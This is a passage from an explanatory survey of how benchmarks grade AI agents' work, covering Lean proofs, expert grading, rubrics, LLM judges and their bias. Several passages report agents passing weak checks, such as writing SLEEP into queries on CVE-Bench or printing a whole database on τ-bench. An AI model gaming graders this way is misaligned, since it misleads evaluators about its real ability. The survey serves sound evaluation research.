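| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 | 0.289 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 | 0.224 |
| Sonnet 4.6, one call without feedback | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 | 0.209 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.6% | 4.3% | 0.156 | 0.111 |
| Leanstral v2 | 29.2% | 6.5% | 0.058 | 0.103 |

All files from the two leading agents type-checked, but their theorems had little in common with the reference theorems. Gemini had the highest equivalence, 0.156, but it ran on a different selection of tasks and only about a fifth of its files compiled. Feedback from Lean helped Claude Code get every file to compile, but its equivalence was no better than that of the same model answering once without feedback. This makes sense because Lean detects errors in a file but not missing theorems.

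The score is less strict than its formula suggests. Miranda and colleagues average each factor over all tasks before multiplying. Suppose an agent proves trivial theorems in one task and states perfect theorems without proving any in another. Each task alone scores zero. The averages are C = 1, P = 0.5 and E = 0.5, so the overall score is 0.63. The same can happen within one file, because the judge compares statements whether or not the agent proved them. (Miranda and colleagues also release scores for each task, which avoid the first problem.)

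No factor directly compares the agent's Lean function with the Python original either. Early versions of the score ran the reference's tests and theorems on the agent's function, but correct work often failed because it represented the data differently from the reference. Miranda and colleagues say that a high score does not certify the Python program.

### How far to trust the judge

Nobody has directly calibrated the judge behind the equivalence figures against people. Miranda and colleagues compared a different judge, built on GPT-5.3-Codex, with human ratings of 75 files. The correlation was 0.61, but the rank correlation was only 0.38. The human ratings were also noisy, with an average correlation of 0.50 between pairs of raters. The equivalence judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, might also have favoured its own style, because it was judging theorems written by Claude Code running the same model.

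A theorem stronger than the reference can also lose marks, because the judge rates equivalence. For most purposes, the agent's theorems would only need to imply the reference theorems. Miranda and colleagues suggest a future version that tries to prove this implication in Lean before asking a model.

The references are also unfinished. An AI model drafted them and people revised them, but they contain proofs for only about 57% of their theorems, and an unproved theorem may be false. Most importantly, no second expert attempted the tasks. If an expert working alone also scored 0.2 or 0.3, much of the gap would come from the freedom to choose different theorems. The results are good evidence that the agents' theorems differ from the references, but much weaker evidence of how many of the agents' theorems are inadequate.

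### Defects in the reference statements

In June 2026, Ammanamanchi and colleagues published an audit of five widely used Lean mathematics benchmarks. They ran automatic checks on 13 versions of these benchmarks, about 10,000 problems in all, and got 4,833 findings. Most are warnings that a statement might not mean what its author intended, for example because it divides by a number that could be zero (Lean defines division by zero as 0). 398 of the findings came with mechanical proof of a defect, such as a counterexample or a set of conditions that nothing can satisfy.

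These counts aren't error rates. The 13 versions overlap, so the same defect can be counted several times, and half of the 398 come from axioms in a single benchmark, ProverBench. But automatic checks can't detect whether a formal statement has left out part of the original problem, so they probably missed some defects.

Defects in formal statements can lower or raise scores. Two provers solved none of 20 problems whose formal statements were unprovable. After Ammanamanchi and colleagues corrected the statements, one prover solved three of the problems and the other solved two. Statements that are too weak raise scores instead, and when other researchers repaired such statements in the ProofNet benchmark, pass rates fell. A capable prover can expose a weak statement. One AI system solved a problem posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős because the formal version required less than he had intended,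 and only the suspiciously easy proof revealed the mistake.

Language models can help find these defects, but only as a first filter. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so someone who understands both the problem and Lean still has to read what it flags.

### Why QEDBench used people

Most mathematicians write proofs in ordinary language, which proof checkers can't process. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) wanted to grade university-level proofs of this kind. They decided against Lean because preparing formal versions requires so many resources that it limits a benchmark's size. They also couldn't rely on model judges, because they wanted to measure how reliable those judges were.

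Forty-eight experts spent more than 1,000 hours grading over 1,300 proofs that five models had written for 272 problems. Each expert graded proofs in their own field on a six-step scale from 0 to 1. Two experts graded each proof where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The experts gave full credit to any complete proof, even if it used a different approach from the reference solution.

The comparison supports their caution about judges. Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, while the experts passed 67.7%. Claude Opus 4.5's scores were up to 0.18 too high on average.

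The effort Lean requires is a weaker argument against it than it looks, at least for a benchmark that many models will take, because people write a formal statement once but have to grade every new model's proofs. A thousand hours for 1,300 proofs is about 45 minutes each, roughly what CLEVER reports for one specification, although university-level statements would probably take longer. A better reason for human grading is that Lean would change the task. A written proof may skip steps that any specialist can fill in, and a student or colleague has to be able to follow it. Lean's kernel wouldn't check whether the skipped steps were reasonable to omit or whether a reader could follow the proof.

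### Proofs about working software

The amount of work required has also kept proofs out of most software. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), verifying the C compiler CompCert took about three person-years, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

Kleppmann predicts that AI will make formal verification mainstream, because cheaper proofs would let developers verify much more software. The benefit will depend on which properties the proofs establish. For example, an agent might prove only that single-threaded test programs built from a software library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

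Each phrase in that claim limits what was proved. The proof doesn't cover larger inputs, multithreaded programs, or programs that use the library in ways the test programs don't. It also doesn't show that the library computes the right results, since a function can return a wrong number without any memory error. But a narrow claim is easy to state. "No memory errors" means much the same thing in every library, while a full specification would require someone to decide what each function is for.

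This is also the main reason proof checking is rare in benchmarks of general professional work. An expert can say whether a market analysis is persuasive or a slide deck is clear, but can't write a theorem that is true only of the good ones. The invoice rule is exact enough to state as a theorem, but the quality of the note to finance staff isn't. Even when a rule is exact, the person who knows it is often an accountant or a lawyer who can't read Lean. A second expert then has to write the formal statement, and the two have to agree on what it means.

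The software professionals use is another obstacle. Spreadsheets calculate with floating-point numbers (rounded binary fractions). Lean's built-in floating-point numbers support calculation but not general proofs. Databases and email servers are outside the proof, so it has to assume that they behave as documented.

The finance department's routine may also be written in Python, in which case a theorem about the Lean function `split` applies to a different program. The verifier can run both programs on thousands of random invoices and credit notes and compare the shares, but such tests can't prove that the two always agree. Alternatively, the company could run the Lean version, so that the theorem applies to the code that splits its invoices.

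## Grading with rubrics and judges

An expert can tell whether finance staff will understand the agent's note, which proof checkers, tests and comparisons of database states can't check. For GDPval, experts compared whole deliverables. They can instead write down what they would look for, and a judge can then apply that list to any number of deliverables.

### From a standard to a list of criteria

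To assess whether the note is clear and useful, the designer can work out what staff need to know after reading it and turn each answer into a criterion. For example, the note should state that the old routine could leave the shares short of the invoice total, that the agent recomputed March, and which departments pay the leftover cents. A judge can answer yes or no to each criterion and quote the relevant sentence. "The note clearly explains the change" is a worse criterion because two careful readers can disagree about whether a note meets it, and a reader can reject the note without identifying anything missing.

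A badly organised note could still meet all three criteria. Mazeika and colleagues gave up on rubrics for the Remote Labor Index because of failures like this.

For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai et al., 2025), 182 legal and finance professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria, with 10 to 30 criteria per question. Each criterion had to be correct, cover a single aspect, have a yes-or-no answer that most readers would agree on, and contain everything the judge needs. Together, the criteria for a question had to cover a perfect answer without overlapping. One question is how a bank can keep its liquidity ratio above the legal minimum during a market shock. One of its criteria requires at least three numerical warning triggers, rather than just "useful early warnings", and lists acceptable examples, so a judge needs little knowledge of banking to apply it. But the rules are hard to follow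 consistently. Another criterion for the same question requires all four steps on a list, so an answer with three earns none of the 10 points.

Experts' first drafts of rubrics often need revision. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) asked professionals in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting to write 15 to 60 criteria per task and justify each one. The professionals spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, yet reviewers marked 41.4% of the criteria as needing improvement at some stage.

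In *JobBench*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) wrote 4,631 criteria for 130 tasks in 35 occupations, an average of 35.6 per task. They found that ambiguity was the main reason different judges disagreed about the same answer. An AI agent first audited each candidate task and its criteria, and then human annotators removed weak criteria. Finally, several agents attempted each task repeatedly, and the task stayed in the benchmark only if their runs together met more than 90% of its criteria. About 71% of the candidate tasks passed all three stages.

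The trial runs remove criteria that nobody could meet, but they also remove tasks that are too hard for current agents. Since a judge decides what the agents achieved, an impossible criterion can survive if the judge wrongly passes it. Li and colleagues report that agents met 95.4% of the final criteria at least once, which mostly reflects this filter.

### Weights and negative criteria

Some criteria matter more than others, so designers usually give them weights. For PRBench, experts first chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a whole-number weight between −10 and 10, excluding zero. A negative weight belongs to a criterion that describes a fault. If wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and mᵢ is 1 if the answer fits the description and 0 if it doesn't, then

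score = (sum of all wᵢmᵢ) / (sum of the positive wᵢ).

Suppose the rubric for the note has these four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Agent's note | Blank note |
|---|---|---|---|
| States that the old routine could leave the shares short | +10 | yes | no |
| States that the agent recomputed March | +6 | yes | no |
| States which departments pay the leftover cents | +4 | no | no |
| Wrongly states that other months changed too | −8 | yes | no |
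| Score | | 0.40 | 0 |

The agent's note earns 10 + 6 − 8 = 8 of the 20 available points. A note containing only the false statement would score −8/20 = −0.40. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores over all questions before changing a negative result to zero, so a harmful answer to one question can cancel credit earned on another.

The score depends on how the designer words the fault. If the last criterion were instead "Doesn't claim that other months changed", with a weight of +8, the agent's note would earn 16 of 28 points, or 0.57. For comparisons between categories of criteria, Akyürek and colleagues use a second formula that removes this difference. With P as the sum of the positive weights and N as the sum of the negative ones,

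normalised score = (sum of all wᵢmᵢ − N) / (P − N).

This gives 0.57 with either wording. However, it also gives the blank note 0.29 for avoiding an error it had no chance to make.

Li and colleagues group criteria into weighted "chains", and a chain earns its weight only if the work meets every criterion in it. A chain for a reporter's task might require the right pollution reading, the right legal limit and the right conclusion about whether the water exceeded it. An agent that only guesses the conclusion gets nothing. As with whole-table credit, a single mistake by the judge can make a correct chain lose all its weight. If the judge wrongly fails 7% of the criteria that the work meets and its errors are independent, a correct chain of four criteria will lose its weight about a quarter of the time.

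### Invented requirements and repeated penalties

Writing thousands of criteria by hand is expensive, so some designers have a language model write them. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, did this for a verifier that grades agents' work on websites. Their impression was that better rubrics accounted for about half of the verifier's improvement during development.

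A common fault in model-written rubrics was the phantom criterion, a requirement the user never stated. In one case, a user asked an agent to find a live music event in Nashville on Eventbrite, then find songs by its performers on Spotify. The model's rubric included points for ticket information, a link to the event and links to the songs, none of which the user had asked for. The agent scored 5 out of 9 and failed. With a rubric limited to what the user had asked for, the same run scored 5 out of 6 and passed.

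Another fault was penalising one error several times. An agent had to list the members of NSYNC and the Backstreet Boys and find the net worth of the one with the longest last name. It chose Timberlake when the answer was Kirkpatrick. If one criterion covers identifying the singer and another covers finding Kirkpatrick's net worth, the agent loses points on both for a single miscount. Rosset and colleagues grade each step on the information the agent had at that point, so the agent loses points for choosing the wrong singer but not for correctly looking up Timberlake's net worth.

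This is a fair account of how the agent worked, but the user still got the wrong answer. Rosset and colleagues therefore report a process score and a separate verdict on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login page it can't pass gets full marks for process but fails on outcome.

Some criteria apply only in certain circumstances. One user wanted the price of a window seat on a direct flight between Singapore and Langkawi, or to be told if there were no flights on the given dates. If there are no flights, the verifier drops the price criterion from both the points earned and the points available. Rosset and colleagues also found that a model that writes and applies a rubric in the same step tends to choose criteria that fit what the agent did, so their verifier writes the rubric from the task alone.

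### How the judge gets its evidence

AutoRubric's judge reads the trajectory, Archipelago's reads text extracted from the delivered files, and Agent-as-a-Judge and Gandalf open the files themselves with tools. Agent-as-a-Judge follows a planned sequence of steps and uses its own file readers, while Gandalf selects which files to open and what code to run for each criterion.

Dücker and colleagues built BankerVerifierBench to compare these four verifiers. It uses 24 randomly chosen tasks from BankerToolBench, a set of 100 assignments for junior investment bankers that take a person about five hours each. An agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro or GLM-5 did each task once. The rubrics have 2,464 criteria in total, with a median of 104 per task. Two practising bankers independently opened the files and judged every criterion, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements and corrected mistakes.

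The bankers agreed on 92.1% of the criteria. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because both marked most criteria as met. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If each banker marks about two thirds of the criteria as met, they will agree about 55% of the time by chance, so κ = (0.92 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or about 0.82.

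The same imbalance makes accuracy a poor measure of a verifier. In the final labels, 66.3% of the criteria are met, so a verifier that accepts everything is 66.3% accurate but finds no faults. Dücker and colleagues instead use F1 to measure how well the criteria a verifier marks as unmet match those unmet in the final labels. A verifier that accepts everything has an F1 of zero.

| Verifier | Evidence | Accuracy | F1 on unmet criteria | Cost for 24 tasks |
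|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf | Files, opened with tools as needed | 90.8% | 0.864 | $9.81 |
| Archipelago | Text extracted from files | 89.7% | 0.852 | $46.73 |
| AutoRubric | Trajectory | 88.9% | 0.80–0.86 | $80.92 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | Files, opened in planned steps | 81.5% | 0.702 | $53.25 |

All four used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. AutoRubric's range is derived from its error rate. F1 is useful because accuracy alone can hide a high rate of false passes. Agent-as-a-Judge was 81.5% accurate but wrongly passed 296 of the 831 unmet criteria (36%), compared with 14% for Gandalf.

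Gandalf is cheap because it grades about half of a rubric in each session and doesn't have to reopen the files for every criterion. AutoRubric resends the whole trajectory for each criterion, and grading a single task with GPT-5.4 as the judge cost $189. Producing the work for all 24 tasks cost $14.36.

### Which criteria are hard to judge

Dücker and colleagues also had a language model sort the criteria into nine groups by the kind of checking they require. The last four columns show each verifier's error rate.

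| What the verifier has to check | Share of criteria | Gandalf | Archipelago | Agent-as-a-Judge | AutoRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calculated figure, by recomputing it | 21.2% | 7.0% | 9.0% | 19.3% | 11.8% |
| Fonts, colours, layout and branding | 16.5% | 16.1% | 16.2% | 25.0% | 17.0% |
| A number copied from a source | 16.2% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 11.8% | 5.9% |
| Presence of required files, sections and columns | 13.1% | 4.9% | 7.0% | 13.6% | 7.0% |
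| A value that should match across sheets or files | 9.2% | 15.4% | 14.5% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Titles, tab names and other labels | 9.1% | 9.0% | 10.3% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| Disclosures and written arguments | 5.2% | 10.3% | 8.0% | 14.5% | 9.3% |
| Dates and the order of periods | 5.0% | 7.0% | 14.1% | 12.2% | 11.1% |
| Accounting signs and conventions | 4.6% | 10.9% | 13.0% | 23.9% | 16.2% |

Opening the files did not always make a verifier more accurate. Agent-as-a-Judge opened them and did worst overall, probably because its general-purpose readers recover little about formulas and layout. AutoRubric never opened them and was only about two points less accurate than Gandalf. It did best on criteria about things the trajectory records, such as a number the agent writes into a cell. Every verifier had trouble tracing values across files.

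The value of each kind of evidence also depends on the work. On a second, unpublished set of 396 criteria about personal tasks such as sending messages and managing calendars, Archipelago's error rate rose from 10.3% to 21.8%. A message sent through an application may leave nothing in a document for the software to extract. On the same set, AutoRubric reached an F1 of 0.934 for $1.43, while Gandalf reached 0.955 for $7.68. For such tasks, a judge that reads only the trajectory may be sensible.

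The comparison is between whole systems, so it can't prove which part of Gandalf's design helps. Turning off Gandalf's access to the agent's data services or removing its written guidance on banking conventions made no measurable difference to F1. Many criteria already state the expected value, which leaves less for the data access or guidance to add. RewardKit, a separately developed verifier that also works inside the agent's environment, came within about 0.01 of Gandalf's F1 with each of four models and cost 24–44% less. This suggests that the general approach matters more than the details of either program.

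### Coding runs and research reports

In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models as judges by giving them all the same evidence. Their benchmark, RuVerBench, has 2,458 pairs of an output and a criterion, with 1,615 on research reports and 843 on the trajectories of coding agents. Two groups of people labelled every pair and agreed on 90.4% (κ = 0.81), and the researchers settled the disagreements.

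They measure balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that the judge accepts and the share of unmet criteria that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything therefore scores 50%.

| Judge | Research reports | Coding trajectories | Criteria on tool use in coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% | 90.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% | 89.7% |
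| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.4% | 83.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.3% | 70.8% | 61.4% |
| People | 94.5% | 90.5% | |

The best judges graded about as well as people, even though people had a slight advantage because the final labels were based partly on their own labels. But a judge that does well on reports may not do well on trajectories. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-35B scored almost the same on reports but were 12 points apart on coding. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens, about seven times the length of the reports, and a criterion about tool use may require the judge to check every tool call.

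Judges can also be misled by behaviour that looks right. In one example, the agent had instructions not to reveal secret keys and not to mention that rule. When a user asked for a key, the agent refused and cited the rule. The criterion was whether the agent had avoided disclosing its hidden instructions, but the judge passed the agent because it had kept the key secret.

### Bias towards particular providers

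A judge that is equally generous to every model raises all the scores without changing the ranking, but one that favours a particular provider's models can change it. Wang and colleagues measured this favouritism with answers from OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek's R1 and xAI's Grok 4. For each model, they subtracted the share of criteria that human experts had marked as met from the share that the judge had marked as met. The bias index is the largest of the three differences minus the smallest.

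| Judge | o3 | R1 | Grok 4 | Bias index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | +2.3 | +2.5 | +2.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | +5.5 | +4.6 | +5.0 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | +0.7 | +2.5 | +1.8 | 1.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −6.5 | −5.2 | −10.2 | 5.0 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | −0.5 | −5.6 | −5.0 | 5.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | −14.5 | −2.1 | −0.7 | 13.8 |

GPT-4.1 gave scores that were about five points too high, but the error was nearly the same for all three models, so it would be a reasonable judge for ranking them. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored o3 almost exactly right and the other two too low, which would be enough to reverse a three-point lead.

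Judges didn't always favour their own provider. GPT-4.1 nano was by far the harshest judge of o3, another OpenAI model, and Grok 4 was more generous to R1 than to itself. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce bias. The bias index of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, rose from 0.6 at low effort to 3.0 at high effort, largely because the model became more generous to o3.

Wang and colleagues chose gpt-oss-120b for their benchmark, with high effort for physics, chemistry and questions of style and low effort for everything else. This lowered the bias index to 0.5, at a cost of $0.70 per run. They picked these settings after seeing the results on the same data, so the bias may be larger on new tasks.

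Bias can also come from the rubric. Gemini 2.5 Pro generated both the criteria and the reference answers for an earlier benchmark, DeepResearch-Bench. According to Wang and colleagues, it then scored far higher than the other models, with more than 97% of the available marks on every dimension.

### Are judges too lenient and unstable?

Some judges are too lenient. Rosset and colleagues tested two existing verifiers for web agents on 140 human-labeled runs, and WebVoyager passed 45% of the failed runs while WebJudge passed 22%. Leniency varies with the model, however. When they replaced WebVoyager's model with GPT-5.2, its false pass rate fell to 10%, but its false fail rate rose from 24% to 44%. Their own verifier passed 1% of the failed runs and rejected 32% of the successful ones, so harshness is the bigger concern for anyone relying on it.

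Two judges can have similar F1 scores but make different mixes of errors. On BankerVerifierBench, Gandalf's F1 was 0.864 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.849 with GPT-6.1-Sol, a difference within the margin of error. With Gemini, Gandalf made about as many false passes as false fails and marked 66.4% of the criteria as met, compared with the bankers' 66.3%. With GPT-6.1-Sol, it made far fewer false passes but many more false fails, and marked only about 56% as met. A company that wants to catch bad work might prefer GPT-6.1-Sol, but on a leaderboard that judge would understate the agents' average performance by about ten points.

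It is harder to tell whether judges are as good as people. Rosset and colleagues report that their verifier agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, with a kappa of 0.58 compared with 0.53–0.57. But the reviewers gave those labels after seeing the verifier's verdict and reasoning. Against their original verdicts, its kappa was only 0.39. Reviewers may have deferred to the verifier, but some had clearly missed things. One had accepted a search for the cheapest certified Porsche 911 because the agent had set all the right filters, then changed the verdict when the verifier's reasoning showed a cheaper car in the results.

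Wang and colleagues graded with GPT-4.1 three times, and its agreement with the experts and its bias index each changed by no more than 0.2 points. Individual verdicts can still change from run to run when the totals are stable, but those changes matter less in an average over thousands of criteria. Rosset and colleagues found much more variation, with kappa ranging from 0.64 to 0.71 on identical prompts. They attribute this to the model writing a different rubric each time, which a fixed rubric would prevent. Majority voting also reduces instability, though Peng and colleagues found that each additional vote helps less.

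A cheaper judge can give nearly the same scores. Li and colleagues compared Grok 4.1 Fast with Claude Opus 4.5 as judges and found that their total scores were within 0.7 points of each other, though Grok cost about a twentieth as much. The two are therefore interchangeable for the leaderboard, but their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate, since both could be too lenient.

Human agreement also limits how well anyone can assess a judge. In a test on 101 PRBench tasks, Akyürek and colleagues found that o4-mini agreed with experts (kappa 0.60) about as well as the experts agreed with each other (0.59). Both figures are much lower than the bankers' 0.82, even though independent experts had approved 93.9% of PRBench's criteria as accurate and relevant. Experts can agree that a criterion is fair and still disagree about whether an answer meets it. When that happens, the designer needs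 to rewrite the criterion, because replacing the judge won't help much.

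## Choosing a check for each kind of output

The designer has to choose a check for each requirement, because a proof about the invoice routine can't show that finance staff will understand the note, and grading the note with a rubric doesn't test whether the ledger is right. The field of work is also a poor guide to which check to use, since benchmarks in the same field use different ones. Among the benchmarks that Xu and colleagues list, LegalBench compares legal labels with stored answers, while Harvey LAB uses a language model to grade legal documents. In medicine, MedCode compares clinical codes with stored ones, and MedScribe uses a model to grade clinical notes.

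### Five questions for each requirement

The designer first writes each requirement as a sentence that is either true or false of the finished work, and splits any sentence that contains two requirements. Anthropic suggests that two experts working separately should reach the same verdict on a good task. If they wouldn't agree on whether the work meets a requirement, no check can grade that requirement reliably, and the designer has to rewrite it.

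The designer then asks these questions in order:

1. Is there one right value, or a short list or range of right values? If so, store it and match the output against it.
2. Is success a change in a system? If so, inspect the system's state before and after the run.
3. Can the verifier run the output? If so, test it.
4. Must the requirement hold for every input, and can someone state it formally? If so, ask for a proof and run a proof checker.
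5. Does the requirement need expert judgment? If so, write a rubric for a judge, or ask an expert.

The first question answered "yes" usually gives the main check, and a later "yes" can give a supporting one. But if a requirement must hold for every input, the designer should go on to the fourth question even if the verifier can run the program. If a requirement concerns how the agent worked, such as whether it asked for approval first, the same questions apply to the trajectory or the system's logs.

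This order puts cheap, repeatable checks first. It also follows Anthropic's advice to grade with code where possible, use models where necessary, and use people sparingly for extra validation.

A passing result is meaningful only if the check tests the requirement itself rather than something easier to measure. CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit flaws in web applications, includes an attack that makes a database pause and extracts information from the delay. Its verifier searched the database log for the command SLEEP. But a command can appear in the log without running, so agents could pass by writing SLEEP anywhere in a query. According to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, this overstated performance by 32.5 percentage points. Grading a note's clarity by its word count would be the same kind of mistake.

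### Main checks, supporting checks and likely errors

The table applies the questions to nine common outputs. It is a starting point, because one report may contain a table, a forecast and a recommendation that each need a different check.

| Output | Main check | Supporting check | Error to expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | Match with a stored value or range | Judge for answers that fail the match | False fail of a right answer in another form |
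| Table | Match cell by cell, with rows paired by a key | Recalculation with changed inputs, if there are formulas | False fail of a whole table because of one cell |
| Code | Hidden tests | Rubric for readability and project conventions | False pass of a fault on untested inputs |
| Record change | Comparison of the states before and after | Logs, for order and permission | False pass of damage outside the compared records |
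| Proof | Proof checker | Expert review of the statement | False pass of a valid proof of the wrong statement |
| 3D design | Geometric comparison, or tests of constraints | Separate measurement of small features | False pass of a small but serious fault |
| Media | Narrow questions to a judge that can see or hear the work | Code checks of format, length and match with a reference | False pass of work that only looks or sounds right |
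| Report | Rubric with one fact or argument per criterion | Matching of figures, and a check of claims against sources | False pass of a report that meets the criteria but is hard to use |
| Advice | Expert judgment, or a judge with an expert's rubric | Matching of the facts and calculations behind it | False fail of sound advice that the rubric's author didn't foresee |

A check on short answers can be too strict or too lenient. Anthropic found that the grader for CORE-Bench rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". After the company fixed this and other faults and gave the agent a less restrictive harness, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%, though Anthropic doesn't report how much of the rise came from number matching. A verifier that only searches for the right text will pass an agent that lists every possible answer. In a few tasks in τ-bench, a customer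 service benchmark, an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

A judge can handle both problems if the answer is short. *ExCyTIn-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of cyber threat investigations, uses a language model as the judge because string matching would reject an email address that contains the right user name. Its designers reviewed 163 of the judge's verdicts and found no errors, which is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 1.8% at 95% confidence. They attribute this largely to each answer being a single string, so the result isn't evidence that a judge can grade a long report as accurately.

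State checks on record changes usually err by missing damage, but they can also reward an agent for doing nothing. In 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, and success means leaving the database unchanged. An agent that returned empty responses passed all of these and outscored an agent built on GPT-4o. The designer could fix this by also requiring the agent to explain the refusal and using a judge to check the explanation. State checks can also reject a solution that is better than the expected one. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task after finding a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better.

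For code, the input generator should vary every property of the input that can affect how the program behaves. KernelBench, a benchmark of programs for graphics chips, varied the numbers in its test inputs but not their shapes or their layout in memory. As a result, it overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

Reports need more than one kind of check. Anthropic recommends checking that the sources support the claims, that the report covers the key facts, and that the sources are authoritative. A report that made one well-supported claim and left out everything else would pass a source check, so the grader also needs to check coverage. Coverage isn't enough on its own either, because a report can contain all the key facts along with several invented ones.

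Advice is the hardest output to grade. If the advice is to refinance a loan, a verifier can check the interest rate and the repayments, but whether to refinance also depends on the client's circumstances and tolerance for risk. Even the experts who graded legal and financial answers for PRBench agreed only moderately with each other.

### Allotting checks to the invoice task

The finance department asked for four things, but the task has at least nine requirements:

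| Requirement | Main check | Supporting check |
|---|---|---|
| The routine splits invoices as instructed | Hidden tests, including credit notes | Property tests on random amounts |
| The rest of the program still works | Regression tests | |
| The shares add up to the total for every invoice | Lean proof | Comparison of the Lean and working versions on random invoices |
| The ledger rows for March are correct | Match with reference rows | Check that the shares add up |
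| No other records changed | Comparison of the states before and after | |
| The controller approved the change first | Ordered log of the request, approval and change | |
| The note states what was wrong and what changed | Rubric, applied by a judge | |
| The figures in the note agree with the ledger | Match with the values in the database | |
| Finance staff can understand the note | Rubric, applied by a judge | A finance employee reads a sample of notes |

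For the March rows, the answer to both of the first two questions is yes, because success is a change in a database and each row has one right value. The instructions assign leftover cents to departments in order, so the designer can compute the correct rows with a trusted routine.

Comparing the note's figures with the agent's own ledger seems better here than comparing them with the reference, because another check already covers the ledger. If the ledger is wrong and the note repeats its figures accurately, comparing the note with the reference penalises one mistake twice. Comparing it with the ledger tests only whether the note reports the ledger accurately.

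Code can decide seven of the nine requirements, including the proof. The judge's part is still important because if staff misunderstand the note, they may reverse the correction next month.

### How Agents' Last Exam keeps most grading in code

Sun and colleagues apply a similar preference for code to the whole of Agents' Last Exam, but they go further and turn away most work that only the fifth question would cover. They admit a task if it reflects how professionals really work, takes an expert substantial time, and has an output that a program can check or that a clear rubric can tie to something observable. Task authors can choose from seven artifact modes, each a way of grading one type of output:

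| Mode | What the verifier uses | What decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact or hashed value | A short string or its fingerprint | Code | A secret extracted from a program in a security puzzle |
| Structured table | Fields with reference values and tolerances | Code | Figures from a company's annual filing |
| Geometry | Distances between surfaces or sets of points | Code | A part cut by following the agent's toolpath |
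| Visual appearance | Images beside reference images | Vision model | A remade computer game |
| System state | The state of a game or simulation after fixed inputs | Code | An energy simulation of a building |
| Free text | A rubric | Language model | The written part of a summary of equity research |
| Executable output | Held-out tests or a trusted program | Code | A data pipeline |

The modes for exact values, tables and geometry compare the output with a reference. The mode for system state inspects that state, the mode for executable output runs tests, and the other two modes rely on a judge. No mode is devoted to formal proofs. Most tasks combine two or more modes.

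Code can grade work even in fields that seem to depend on taste, if the deliverable is chosen carefully. In a music task, the agent turns a recording into a printed score and a MIDI file, which stores the notes as data. A program can then compare the pitches and rhythms with a reference. In a radiology task, two readers have each drawn a box around a suspected abnormality on nine chest X-rays. The agent chooses the better box for each image, and the verifier compares its choices with hidden answers. The work still requires expert judgment, but an expert already supplied it when preparing the answers.

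In a talk, Sun and colleagues describe other ways to make a task checkable, such as giving full credit to any number within a set range, or storing several acceptable answers when only a few exist. For toolpaths, the program checks that the tool doesn't collide with anything and that the finished part has the right shape, so the agent can take any route that meets those conditions.

That example conflicts with advice to contributors from Snorkel AI (2026), a company with researchers among the benchmark's authors. Its post *Agents' Last Exam: can AI agents actually do real jobs?* says that "open-ended work with infinite valid outputs is not suitable". Yet the benchmark accepts the toolpath task, even though one part can have a practically unlimited number of valid toolpaths. A task can have any number of valid outputs as long as code can recognise them.

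If grading a task requires a model, the task's author writes narrow yes-or-no questions for it, and code combines the answers. For the remade game, one question is whether a screenshot shows an orange, sun-like circle in the top-left corner of the window, which identifies the software the agent was supposed to use. Other questions are whether the map layout and the player's status match the original. For a 3D model, one question is whether its surface texture has obvious seams or stretching.

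Narrow questions make it clear what the judge should look at, and an expert can answer them from the same image. Sun and colleagues say their prompts never ask for a general verdict, but one asks whether the whole object is "coherent and complete enough to pass", which is close to a general verdict. Another prompt requires an image of music software or a synthesiser as evidence that the agent used it, so an agent that produced the same sound with a script would fail. This contradicts their statement elsewhere that they grade only the outcome.

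Code alone grades 93.2% of the task workflows, which are procedures that may each have several tasks with different inputs. A model helps grade the other 6.8%. Sun and colleagues got these figures by scanning the published scoring programs for calls to the benchmark's judging functions, so the figures don't cover the private tasks or show how much of the total score depends on models. Sun and colleagues had also already rejected or redesigned tasks that code couldn't grade, so the 93.2% figure doesn't apply to professional work in general.

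### Should a benchmark leave out work that code can't check?

Sun and colleagues give three reasons for avoiding model judges. Judge models change between releases, so the ranking could change even if the agents didn't. General questions about whether a result looks right are too vague to separate nearly correct work from correct work, which is the most important distinction for the benchmark. Finally, anyone with the saved files can rerun a code-based check without paying for a model.

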